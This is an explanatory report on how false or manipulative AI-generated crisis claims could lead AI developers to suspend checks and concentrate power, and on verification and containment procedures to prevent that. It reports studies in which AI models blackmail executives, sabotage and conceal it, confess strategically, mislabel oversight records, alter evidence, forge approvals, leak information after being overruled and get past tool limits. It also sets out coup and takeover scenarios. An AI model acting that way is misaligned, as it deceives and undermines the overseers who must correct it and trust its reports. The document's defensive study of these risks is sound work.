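# Checking AI-generated crisis claims before an AI developer concentrates emergency power

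## The danger: a claimed crisis as a reason to concentrate power

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They use those systems heavily in their own work, including to watch for intruders and malfunctioning AI. One of these monitoring systems may at some point warn the company's leaders that a spy is on the staff, that someone has copied the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), that another AI system has gone rogue, or that a rival is weeks from a breakthrough. It may also recommend that leaders set normal checks aside until the danger has passed. A crisis claim is a warning of this kind that is written by an AI system or rests mainly on its work. The claim can be true, mistaken or invented, and on the first day leaders may have no way to tell which.

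An AI developer's response to a claimed crisis can do as much damage as the threat. Emergency centralization means moving control of decisions, access or computing power to fewer people, or suspending normal checks, because of a claimed crisis. Some of it may be necessary, but it excludes the people who would ordinarily question it, and the evidence for it comes from an AI system whose reliability is in doubt.

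### AI staff inside the developer

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision, for example by writing and running code or searching company files. About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026). Agents led 26% of the company's AI research and development that month, up from under 1% in February, while people supervised and approved the output.

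Much of this happens under internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. Internal versions can be more capable than anything on sale and may lack the public versions' safeguards. For instance, developers experiment with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones.

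A misaligned AI pursues aims its developers did not intend. This can happen when developers mistakenly reward the wrong behaviour, or when good behaviour learned in training fails to carry over to real use. Some misaligned systems could hide their misalignment by behaving well while they are watched. Inside a company, such a system would resemble a disloyal employee. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) makes this comparison because AI models increasingly have authorized access to information, networks and staff, and understand in detail how the organisation works.

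### How a report turns into a change of control

The feared sequence has four steps.

1. AI agents write, summarize or filter the reports from which leaders learn what is happening in their own company.
2. One of those reports describes a grave threat and recommends extraordinary measures.
3. Leaders suspend checks, because they believe the report or because it suits them.
4. The AI system, an ambitious leader or both use the opening to take control that the checks would have denied them.

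Anthropic's automated monitors already flag roughly 100,000 records of agent activity a week, and people read about 50 of them after AI systems have filtered and summarized the rest. AI agents also analyze the results of safety tests. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues name chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees as the people who make them. An AI system can therefore influence such a decision without any authority to make it, by supplying what those people read.

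The next two steps use a scenario from *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026). The chief executive of a fictional company, Prometheus, relies on an internal AI called Oracle, whose forecasts have repeatedly proved right. One morning, Oracle reports in its briefing, with "high confidence", that the company's main rival is within eight weeks of a breakthrough in automating AI research. The evidence is thin: equipment purchases, some academic hiring and a cryptic remark at a conference. The briefing omits other plausible explanations. Prometheus needs at least twelve more weeks, mainly because of its safety tests, so the chief executive proposes shortening them. The executive team and the board agree and the company deploys early, but the rival turns out to have been several months behind.

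The board's agreement is a weak safeguard because its members had also been taking advice from Oracle for months, and Oracle had been playing down the risks of AI to the chair. This is a shared error, a fault that misleads two checks at once and makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Nobody in the scenario gains personal power, however. It ends with the company weakening its testing, one step short of a change of control.

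*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) points out that leading developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service. Leaders would therefore have good reason to take a report of a spy seriously, and ignoring all such reports would be reckless. But the same weakness would make a false report believable, and AI systems sometimes give false accounts of events.

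### What emergency centralization consists of

At a developer, centralization would mostly take the form of small administrative acts:

- One person, or an AI agent acting for that person, receives access to model weights, training systems or company records without a second approval. The typical developer sketched in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets, and this is the requirement that would lapse.
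- Security staff switch off or narrow the monitoring of certain accounts or models, perhaps on the ground that a spy might be reading the logs.
- Leaders take computing power from safety teams or ordinary research and give it to a small project that answers to them.
- The company shuts staff out of information, and possibly the board as well. In the most restrictive arrangement that Stix and colleagues consider, the chief executive alone can use the newest system.
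- Managers shorten or skip the review that normally comes before a new model goes into use.

Each of these acts can be justified. An investigator hunting a spy needs secrecy, and a company under attack may need to move computing power within the hour. But these acts differ from containment actions, which are narrow, reversible steps, such as pausing a training run or revoking a credential, that limit harm without giving anyone new authority. They are also more dangerous in combination. Unusual access is tolerable while someone else can see how its holder uses it, but if monitoring stops too, a later inquiry may find nothing to examine.

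### What company law already allows

Section 110 of the corporation law of Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, permits a board to adopt emergency bylaws that override the ordinary bylaws and even the certificate of incorporation during an emergency. Under these bylaws, any officer or director can call a board meeting, and the directors who attend can form a quorum (the minimum number for a valid decision), even if there is only one. If there is still no quorum, officers on a list the board approved beforehand can serve as directors. If a company has no emergency bylaws, the officers present at a meeting during an emergency count as directors, in order of rank, as needed for a quorum. In both cases, managers could end up voting on their own proposals.

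The provision dates from the Cold War. An older version, quoted in the law firm BCLP's commentary *Emergency Bylaws Considerations in Light of the COVID-19 Pandemic and Beyond*, applied only when an emergency kept a quorum from meeting. The current version applies whether or not a quorum is available. It covers attacks on the United States or on a place where the company does business, nuclear disasters, catastrophes and any "other similar emergency condition". Delaware's legislature added epidemics and pandemics in July 2020, as the law firm Levenfeld Pearlstein reported in *Delaware Expands Emergency Board Powers in Response to Pandemic* (2020).

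It is uncertain whether stolen model weights or a rogue AI system would qualify. A destructive cyberattack by a foreign state somewhat resembles the events on the list, but a rival's breakthrough is almost nothing like them. Section 110 does not require anyone outside the company to confirm that the emergency exists. Emergency bylaws lapse when the emergency ends, not on a fixed date. People who follow them are liable only for wilful misconduct. The law firm Skadden notes in *Adoption of Emergency Bylaws Continues* (2021) that the section leaves room for other emergency powers consistent with the rest of Delaware's corporation law.

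All of this concerns who may act as the board, but most of the centralizing steps listed above would never reach the board. Deciding who holds a credential, which team gets computing power or how long a test runs is ordinary management. Unless a contract, a law or the company's charter reserves these decisions to someone else, an executive can make them without declaring an emergency, though duties to report to regulators may still apply. Company policy may require a second approval, but management can usually rewrite the policy. A safeguard that took effect only on a formal declaration of emergency would therefore miss most of these steps.

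### The two main sources of the scenario

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how one person or a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to obey, and that AI could remove this check in three ways. Leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal to them alone; someone could build AI systems with secret loyalties; or a few people could keep the most powerful systems for themselves.

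Forethought argues that crises lower scrutiny. War, or the threat of it, could rush AI into military use, and a pandemic or political unrest could lead a head of state to deploy AI systems under emergency powers with little oversight. In one of the report's illustrative scenarios, a head of state brings all frontier AI development into a new agency, citing national security, and gains sole access to a vast AI workforce. He then uses it to carry out a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which the country blames on a foreign power. He uses the attack to justify emergency powers and eventually dissolves the legislature. An inquiry that checked only whether the attack had happened, and not who carried it out, would have confirmed the claim.

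The second source, AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), is a fictional story about the head of an invented company, OpenBrain, who fears that the government will push him aside. He decides to make the company's AI systems secretly loyal to him. He already has an unmonitored helpful-only model and has been collecting administrative permissions, but the company's automated monitoring, which staff set up mainly to catch spies and hackers, could still stop him. The company has recently discovered real Chinese spies. Under cover of a confidential investigation into insider threats, he asks a few compliant employees in the security and alignment teams for the remaining access. They grant it, oversight lapses for a time, and the next generation of AI systems serves him without anyone else knowing. The government later sets up an oversight committee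 and takes away his special access, but too late to make a difference.

The pretext convinces the employees because the threat is real. Testing a crisis claim is separate from testing the proposed remedy, and OpenBrain's staff did neither. Even if they had confirmed that spies had entered the company, they would still have needed to ask why the investigation required one man to have unmonitored access.

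In both stories a human drives the plot and uses the AI as an instrument. Levy and colleagues describe a version in which the AI itself raises the alarm. A forum post, *AI Manufactured Crisis*, gives a cruder version, in which a rogue AI creates or inflates a crisis and then presents itself as the solution. The AI Futures Project observes that a leader using a loyal AI to take power looks basically identical from the outside to an AI using a leader it will later turn on. Even the leader may not know which is happening, so the difference may matter less than it seems to.

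### Reasons for doubt

No developer is publicly known to have gone through the whole sequence, and the evidence for it is mostly scenarios. The OpenBrain story rests on four stated assumptions: developers learn to give AI systems the goals they intend, nobody can reliably check what those goals are, one company has a commanding lead, and its chief executive wants power. The AI Futures Project concedes that the first two are in tension. Assuming AI systems do not themselves take over, its team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator range from 2% to 20%. A cross-posted version of *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes the story as one of a few plausible ones that seem about equally likely.

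One commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* doubted that an AI with a subtle bias towards its chief executive could raise the odds of a dictatorship more than tenfold from a very low starting point. The commenter softened the objection after learning that the AI in the underlying scenario is far better at politics than any human, but kept it for weaker systems. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rate five persuasion scenarios, including the Prometheus one. The median rating for four of the five was "realistic" or "very realistic", but the researchers disagreed sharply on which was most dangerous. The sceptics stressed practical barriers, such as the difficulty of evading monitors and of sustaining a deception across many copies of an AI over a long period. The survey is weak evidence either way, because it asked only eight people to judge written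 stories.

These doubts apply mostly to the last step, and to its most extreme form, world dictatorship, which requires all four assumptions. Even if none of them hold, a leader in a hurry could cut a safety test short because a trusted AI system gave a wrong briefing.

Another objection is that leaders can centralize power without claiming a crisis. Forethought expects that chief executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access on ordinary grounds such as productivity or legal liability. The head of OpenBrain had most of what he needed before he mentioned spies. This limits what any control on crisis claims can achieve. But other people held the last few permissions he needed, and they wanted a reason. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that heads of state likewise need justifications because they need human supporters, and that sufficiently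 powerful AI could free them from that need. If he is right, crisis claims matter most now, while leaders still need some cooperation from other people.

### Which controls exist, and who has adopted them

Both main sources propose controls on power inside a developer. Forethought recommends that several people approve access to models without safeguards, that different teams control different stages of development, and that security work even against senior executives. It also wants outside auditors to look for secret loyalties, and governments and independent experts to be told what the company's AI can do. The AI Futures Project would apply the rule of least privilege to the chief executive, who would have no more access than the job requires, and would put all employees under tamper-proof oversight. Stix and colleagues also propose a dedicated team and a board to supervise internal deployment,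 and emergency plans drawn up with governments.

These controls are meant to work every day. Neither Forethought nor the AI Futures Project sets out a procedure for the hours after a crisis claim arrives. Forethought does call for a red team, which would try to misuse the company's models as an attacker might. A verification team would instead gather its own evidence to find out whether a reported threat is real.

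The remaining parts of such a procedure come from other fields. Intelligence agencies have long used separate teams to challenge their own analysts' conclusions. The tamper-evident record comes from computer security, and in this procedure it would be a provenance log showing who or what produced a report and from which data. Many constitutions require a legislature to approve a state of emergency and set a date on which it expires. Similarly, an external confirmer, a person or body outside the developer, would have to agree before an emergency power took effect, and the power would have a sunset, a fixed time at which it ends unless someone renews it.

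No developer has announced that it has adopted the whole set, though some have parts of it. Requiring several people's approval for the most sensitive assets is common enough that *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* treats it as a baseline. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to letting independent evaluators work inside their companies, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Those evaluators are meant to verify that a developer follows its stated safety practices, not to approve or refuse an emergency power.

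## How AI systems come to make false crisis claims

An AI system can make a false crisis claim because it misread the situation, because its task called for a report and it invented one, because it was trying to manipulate its readers, or because someone had planted false evidence. The cause determines which checks will work. Checking the original data will usually expose a misreading or an invention, but if an intruder has forged that data, the check will seem to confirm the claim.

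### Misreading the situation

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI models run a simulated vending-machine business. Each model started with $500, paid a fee of $2 a day, ordered stock by email and sent a second AI agent to fill the machine. In its shortest run, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so restocking failed. It also wrongly assumed that ten days without sales would end the business, when only ten days of unpaid fees would. It emailed an executive team about imminent collapse and declared the business closed. When it found that the daily fee was still leaving its account, it wrote to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime".

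The complaint followed logically from the earlier mistakes. Money really was leaving the account of a business that the model had recorded as closed, and anyone who checked only the charge would have confirmed it. The error occurred several steps earlier, and waiting for the delivery email would have fixed it.

A smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, checked its inventory only once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of taking payment without delivering. It shortened its deadlines for legal action from 30 days to one second and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

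Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless had the best average result of the nine models, with a mean final net worth of about $2,218 over five runs, against $844 for the one person who tried the task. A good record is therefore weak evidence that a particular alarm is correct, but the chief executive of Prometheus relied on Oracle's good record when it warned of a rival's breakthrough. These models date from early 2025 and today's are far more capable, so the measured rate of such collapses is out of date. Later models can still build a long chain of reasoning on one wrong fact.

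Human reviewers don't always catch an AI system's errors. In a copyright lawsuit, Anthropic's lawyers asked Claude to format a citation to a real article. Claude got the link, year and journal name right, but invented the article's title and authors. The error passed a manual check and went into an expert witness's testimony, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic is forced to apologize after Claude undercuts its legal team*. Anthropic called it an honest mistake.

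### Inventing a report to finish a task

On 18 July 2026, another Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. According to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, it wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect.

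Anthropic had instructed the model to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and then perform them. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases or submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. The model left the optional name and contact boxes blank and sent the tip.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts this and similar incidents into four groups:

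- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- getting around a token or a fee to reach data;
- using URL shorteners to evade the limits on a tool that fetches web pages.

Anthropic attributes most of these incidents to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). That explanation fits the police tip poorly because no restriction blocked the model. Anthropic interprets the transcript as showing that Claude was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone. The company added that further analysis might change this view, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. A law professor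 writing in PhillyVoice's *An AI model's false tip to Philly police* similarly says that the model treated the list of forbidden actions as complete and wrote what a tip typically sounds like.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and notified the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because the website's email system had marked it as spam. Officials did not explain why it was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether the filter would catch a similar message. In a statement quoted in Shore News Network's *AI Is Now Reporting Fake Murders in Philadelphia*, the department called any tip "a lead to assess — not an established fact". Anthropic has since ended that testing process, added a validation step and extended an internet cutoff to all its internal evaluations.

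An AI agent that has to file a threat briefing with a developer's leaders every morning might fill an empty section with a plausible but invented threat if its training rewarded complete briefings. The developer's spam filter probably wouldn't stop the briefing, because the leaders had asked for it.

### Manipulating the people who read the report

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 leading models from several developers would act against a company using them. Each model played "Alex", an AI agent that oversaw email at a fictional company and could send messages without human approval. In the blackmail scenario, Alex read that an executive named Kyle planned to replace it that day and was having an affair. The researchers varied two pressures, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the goal they had given Alex and the company's new direction. They also removed honest alternatives,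 for example by writing emails which implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the chief executive could not be reached.

When both pressures were present, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of samples, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, DeepSeek-R1 in 79%, and GPT-4o in 15%. Llama 4 Maverick never did with the same prompt, but did in 12% of samples after a small addition to the prompt. No model misbehaved when neither pressure was present.

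In a separate demonstration of the same plot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 included a crisis claim in its blackmail. It sent Kyle a message headed "Urgent: Critical National Security Implications of 5pm Transition", where the "transition" was the replacement of an email agent. The message gave him seven minutes to reconsider and hinted at the affair.

Anthropic says that it has fully removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, and blames online text that portrays AI as evil and determined to survive, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But newer models also recognise the tests. Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Haiku 4.5, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, withholds the full results because the model's output often mentioned that it was in a test. *Agentic Misalignment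 in Summer 2026*, by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), roughly measures the effect by reporting that Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal signals of test awareness.

Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures in more recent models. In one simulation, an AI company asked a research agent to run a training experiment that the agent had already objected to. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed interference in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models did so in none of their 200 runs combined.

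In a variant of this simulation, a colleague caught Gemini's sabotage and the model confessed. It reasoned that admitting to being a misaligned agent would start a huge "rogue agent" investigation and stop the experiment. The confession was true, but it served the same goal as the sabotage. A verification team that checked only whether an agent had gone rogue would have confirmed the claim and helped the agent reach that goal.

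Models can also slant their reports about other models. Developers use AI "judges" to label records of AI behaviour, and the labels can determine which records are used in training or reach a human reviewer. Lynch and colleagues gave judges 18 records in which a Claude model had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as an objection to mass surveillance. The correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 74.4%. When the prompt attached that consequence to the opposite label, the rates on the same records fell to 16.7% and 3.3%. In some cases, the judge acknowledged the refusal in its written reasoning before giving the false label.

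Judges from other developers gave the wrong label less often, between 1% and 14% of the time. But the researchers had chosen records that touched on concerns typical of Claude models, so other judges might fail on other subjects. A stricter definition of "non-compliant" cut Mythos Preview's rate to 6.7%, largely because the model then declined to give a usable label in about three quarters of calls.

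These false labels would have hidden a behaviour, but the same cause could also produce false alarms. If a monitoring system's instructions describe what leaders will do when it reports a rogue model, that information may influence whether it reports one.

### Planting evidence for an AI to find

The blackmail tests also show how easily planted evidence can mislead AI models. The researchers had written every email the models read, and the models acted as though the emails were real, except that Claude sometimes stated that it was in a test and misbehaved less when it did. A spy or an ambitious executive with write access to a developer's mailboxes or logs could try to deceive its monitoring agents in the same way.

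In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, the founder of a failing startup had moved $35,000 of company money to his own account. He told the AI agent on his laptop that the entry for the transfer was left over from a planning exercise, and GPT-5.5 replaced it with a generic reserve. Across 20 runs for each model, DeepSeek V4 altered records that could serve as evidence against him in all 20, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. An AI system that later audited those accounts could wrongly report no problems without malfunctioning. Someone could use the same technique to add an entry that incriminates an innocent person.

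Forged evidence can come from another AI system. In a simulated cybersecurity job, Gemini 3.1 Pro deployed security procedures without authorization, forged a manager's name as the approver and tried to create a record of permission afterward.

People can also mislead an AI system by accident. During cybersecurity tests, an outside partner's faulty set-up connected Claude models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access. The models broke into real organisations' systems. CyberScoop reported that one of them, Claude Mythos 5, noticed signs that it was on the real internet but reasoned that it was not, partly because the system date read 2026. Another, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its targets were live and kept attacking. A warning from either model would have been true and worth acting on at once, even though it contradicted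 what the testers believed about their set-up.

### When models report wrongdoing to outsiders

An AI system may also send a crisis claim outside the company before the company's leaders have decided what to do. In a 2025 test described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced*, Claude Opus 4 worked for a fictional drug company and found evidence of manipulated clinical-trial data. It notified the US Food and Drug Administration, the Securities and Exchange Commission and a newsroom without being told to.

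Later models rarely go that far. Lynch and colleagues tested 13 models as agents in a fictional AI company that was about to exaggerate a safety result. It planned to announce that its new model resisted an attack at 150 examples, though an older test had found that the model failed at 15. Leaders reviewed the agent's concern and told it they were confident in the result. Models then sent confidential information outside the company without permission in nine of 260 runs. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in three of its 20 runs, six models did so once each, and the other six never did.

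That count leaves out disclosures made through a person. In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 tried to email outside auditors, but the company's system blocked the message. The model then gave a hesitant junior employee the evidence, laid out her options and helped her word an innocent-looking question for a channel shared with other companies. Researchers elsewhere responded by asking for a new test. The company's leaders could have mistaken that request for independent doubt, although it had started with their own AI agent. The doubt was justified in this case, but a false claim spread the same way would produce a shared error that looked like outside confirmation.

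These tests measure how willing models are to report wrongdoing, not how often they misread the evidence, because the designers wrote real wrongdoing into each scenario. To measure accuracy, researchers would need matching cases in which the suspicious facts have an innocent explanation. *Vending-Bench* came closest, by accident, because the accusations against the supplier and the supposed thieves were both false.

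### How accurate AI-made warnings are

After OpenAI disclosed that its models had breached the AI company Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents of its own, as Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic used AI agents to search the records faster. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. Staff came across them in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator.

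Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found all four known incidents again, but no others of similar severity.

A company that dismissed Claude's findings on principle would have dismissed four real break-ins. But four is a small sample, and because the company already knew about all of them, the result cannot show whether both searches missed other incidents. It also does not give a false-alarm rate, which would require people to check a sample of the less serious cases that Claude flagged.

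Reports of software vulnerabilities are easier to score because a reviewer can try to reproduce the flaw. Invalid AI-written reports burdened the bug bounty of curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data. Bug bounties pay for valid reports, which tempts people to submit whatever an AI system produces. But frontier models also find real flaws. Search Engine Journal reported that during one of Anthropic's evaluations, Claude Mythos Preview identified a weakness in a script on a university's server and used it to run commands there. The model should not have done this, but running the commands successfully proved that the flaw existed.

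Many crisis claims cannot be tested this way. Investigators can check a claim that model weights were stolen against network records, if nobody has altered the records. A claim that a rival is eight weeks from a breakthrough may be impossible to check until the eight weeks have passed, and this kind of claim also puts the most pressure on leaders to act before then.

### From test results to a real alarm

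A developer can't work out the chance that a crisis claim is true from the rates above alone, because that chance also depends on how often real crises occur.

The rates are only rough estimates of how models behave. Each model was run 20 times. By the method that Lynch and colleagues use for their error bars, zero leaks in 20 runs is compatible with a true rate as high as 16%, and three leaks with a true rate from about 5% to 36%. These ranges overlap, so the results do not show that Claude Opus 4.7 leaks more readily than the models that never leaked. The researchers also searched for scenarios that produce failures, which pushes the rates up. Models that recognise a test may behave better than usual, which pushes the rates down, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

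Even low error rates can matter at the scale on which developers use AI. PhillyVoice calculates that if agents carry out a million tasks a day and one in 10,000 goes wrong, about 100 go wrong every day. Most of these errors would have nothing to do with a crisis. But a company running tens of thousands of agents should expect some false alarms even if each agent is very reliable, and the alarms that reach its leaders will tend to be the most dramatic.

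Manipulation is the hardest cause of false claims to estimate from tests. Repeated trials can give some idea of how often honest errors occur, because nobody chooses when they happen. But a misaligned system, or a person feeding it false evidence, could wait until leaders were already worried and choose a claim they could not quickly check, so a low average rate of false reports would give little reassurance about that claim.

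## Which actions can start at once and which must wait

Leaders who receive a crisis claim usually cannot tell in the first hour whether it is true, but they can tell what each proposed response would do. The sorting rule therefore lets containment actions start on suspicion alone but makes emergency powers wait until the verification team has tested the claim. A developer that can stop a possible theft within minutes can then spend hours or days finding out whether there was one. Without the rule, its leaders would have to choose between acting on an untested report and doing nothing during an attack.

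### Three tests for an action

An action can start at once only if it passes all of these tests:

- Can the company undo it? Undoing an action has to repair its effects as well as restore the old settings. An administrator can reinstate a credential in a minute, but nobody can recall a copy of the model weights from an outside server.
- Does it give anyone new authority? The test compares what each person and AI agent could do before and after. Revoking an engineer's access only takes authority away, but handing the engineer's duties to a colleague gives the colleague more.
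- Does it weaken a check? Checks include logs, monitors, second approvals, safety reviews and the presence of people who would notice misuse.

The same tests apply whether a person or an AI agent carries out containment. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an agent at the software company PocketOS that ran into mismatched credentials during a routine task and deleted a production database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands. An agent that responds to suspected intruders should be able to suspend and disconnect things but not delete them.

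### A worked case: an insider is stealing model weights

Suppose a monitoring agent reports that an engineer is copying model weights out of the company, and recommends a confidential investigation under one executive.

| Proposed action | Can the company undo it? | New authority? | Weaker check? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke the engineer's credential | Yes | No | No | Start |
| Pause transfers of weights | Yes | No | No | Start |
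| Save a protected copy of the access logs | Yes | No | No | Start |
| Wipe the engineer's laptop | No | No | Yes, it destroys evidence | Wait |
| Give one executive unlogged access to the weights | Not once the executive uses it | Yes | Yes | Wait |
| Switch off review for a "secret investigation" | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Wait |

The first three actions may stop the theft if the claim is true. If it is false, they inconvenience an innocent engineer and delay some transfers. Giving the executive unlogged access would do nothing more to stop the theft.

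A spy hunt needs secrecy, but mainly from the suspect. Investigators could ask for read-only access to one engineer's records for a week, with a log that the engineer cannot see and the investigators cannot change. They must still wait, because this access would give them new authority, but it is much easier to approve than unlogged access.

Revoking the engineer's credential removes a check if the engineer is also one of the people who must approve access to the weights. Someone could invent a claim to cause this. The company can still suspend the credential, but every decision that needed the engineer's approval should wait until a substitute takes over. The company has to name the substitute in advance, because otherwise the executive who wants the access could choose someone compliant.

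### What a claim must state

Before leaders consider an emergency power, someone should put the claim into a standard form with five entries.

- Who made it: the AI model and version, its instructions, and the person who assigned the task. If an employee submits the claim, the entry should say whether an AI agent suggested it, as Claude Opus 4.5 did when it helped a junior employee to raise a concern.
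- The evidence: the original records and their location, kept apart from the AI system's interpretation of them. A security company's chief operating officer, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, advises treating an agent's account of itself as a claim and relying on logs that other systems create.
- The power requested: who would hold it, over what and for how long, and why containment would not be enough.
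- The stated deadline: what will happen if leaders miss it, and how anyone knows.
- Who gains: the people, teams and AI systems that would end up with more control, or escape some restriction, if leaders agreed.

In the weights case, the deadline entry changes once transfers are paused. The engineer may have been minutes from finishing the copy, but after the pause there may be no deadline left to justify an unlogged investigation. In the Prometheus scenario, the form would have shown Oracle's thin evidence next to the request to shorten safety tests.

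An incomplete form should delay the emergency power but never the containment. A capable AI system or a dishonest executive can fill in every entry convincingly, but they still have to make specific statements that the verification team can check.

### Federal advice on shutdown and restart

On October 16, 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate AI agents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that the practices call AI "super intelligence", or SI, because an executive order told agencies to use that term. The practices define an "SI control incident" as one where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take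 and that compromise the operator's controls.

The shutdown advice closely resembles the containment half of the sorting rule. According to the National Law Review, developers should automatically shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents, revoke the credentials the agent accessed, and preserve model weights and tamper-resistant logs for the investigation. People should verify the key facts, and AI models from a different family should cross-check them. Clubic's *Que faire si l'IA part en vrille ?* notes that whether to pause similar agents depends on the severity of the incident.

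Speed is one reason for shutting down automatically. Participants at a NIST workshop in May warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can react, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. They also found that isolating one machine may not contain an agent that can use many connected services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Containment therefore has to cover everything the agent's credentials can reach. But the October practices tell a developer to revoke only credentials under its own control, and TechRadar points out that affected companies must revoke access within their own systems.

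Restarting requires much more work than stopping. Developers should:

- rebuild from verified copies of the weights, code and tool settings;
- patch or report the weaknesses the agent exploited;
- confirm that monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work;
- check that the strengthened controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying it;
- document the decision to restart and the risk that remains.

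If the incident happened during training, the recovery should not reinforce the behaviour or make it harder to detect. Work should resume only if senior leadership is satisfied with the level of risk, according to The Vanguard USA.

The agencies thus ask for little proof before a shutdown and a great deal before a restart. But their definition of a control incident covers only uninstructed actions, so it would not include an agent switching off logging on an executive's orders. Senior leaders also decide whether to restart, and they may be the people seeking the emergency power.

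### Hard cases for the rule

A pause can do lasting harm even if it is later lifted. A developer that stops its main training run for two weeks over a false report loses two weeks of training, and a rival may move ahead in that time. A faction inside the company could also benefit if the pause stopped a competing team's project and freed its computing power. Sometimes the pause is the whole aim, as it was in a simulation where Gemini 3.1 Pro confessed to its own sabotage.

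Limiting the length and scope of such a pause makes it less useful to whoever wants it. The pause should expire within a day or so unless the verification team finds a reason to extend it, and the paused team should keep its computing power, data and staff. The pause should also cover as little as possible. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that a company which cannot tell how far an incident extends may suspend whole systems unnecessarily. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends working out before any incident what the company can isolate without breaking production, and how much harm doing nothing would cause.

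Containment is harder when the suspect is the monitoring system, because shutting it down leaves the company unable to see what it was monitoring. The October practices partly address this. The Vanguard USA reports that they call for shutdown policies covering monitor outages and tampering. The safest response is to pause the monitored agents along with the monitor. A company that cannot stop all the agents could switch to a second monitor before shutting down the suspect one. Clubic reports that the agencies recommend using several monitoring models, ideally from different families, which makes it less likely that one fault disables them all.

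A plan can also pass the tests one step at a time when it would fail them as a whole. Suppose a company suspends a safety manager's credential on Monday, pauses the manager's project on Tuesday, routes urgent approval requests to a single deputy on Wednesday and moves the security team's reports to a restricted channel on Thursday. An administrator could reverse any of these steps in minutes, and each might look like a small precaution, but together they leave one deputy approving requests that almost nobody else can see.

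The company can catch this by recording who holds which permissions when the claim arrives. Before each new step, it would apply the tests to the total change since then, including that step. It also has to ask who could reverse the steps. If only the deputy can restore the manager's credential, the suspension may be permanent in practice even though it is formally reversible.

### Acting first and reviewing later

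Hospitals and intelligence agencies sometimes let people use an exceptional power immediately and justify it afterward. If that worked at an AI developer, fewer powers would have to wait until the crisis claim had been checked.

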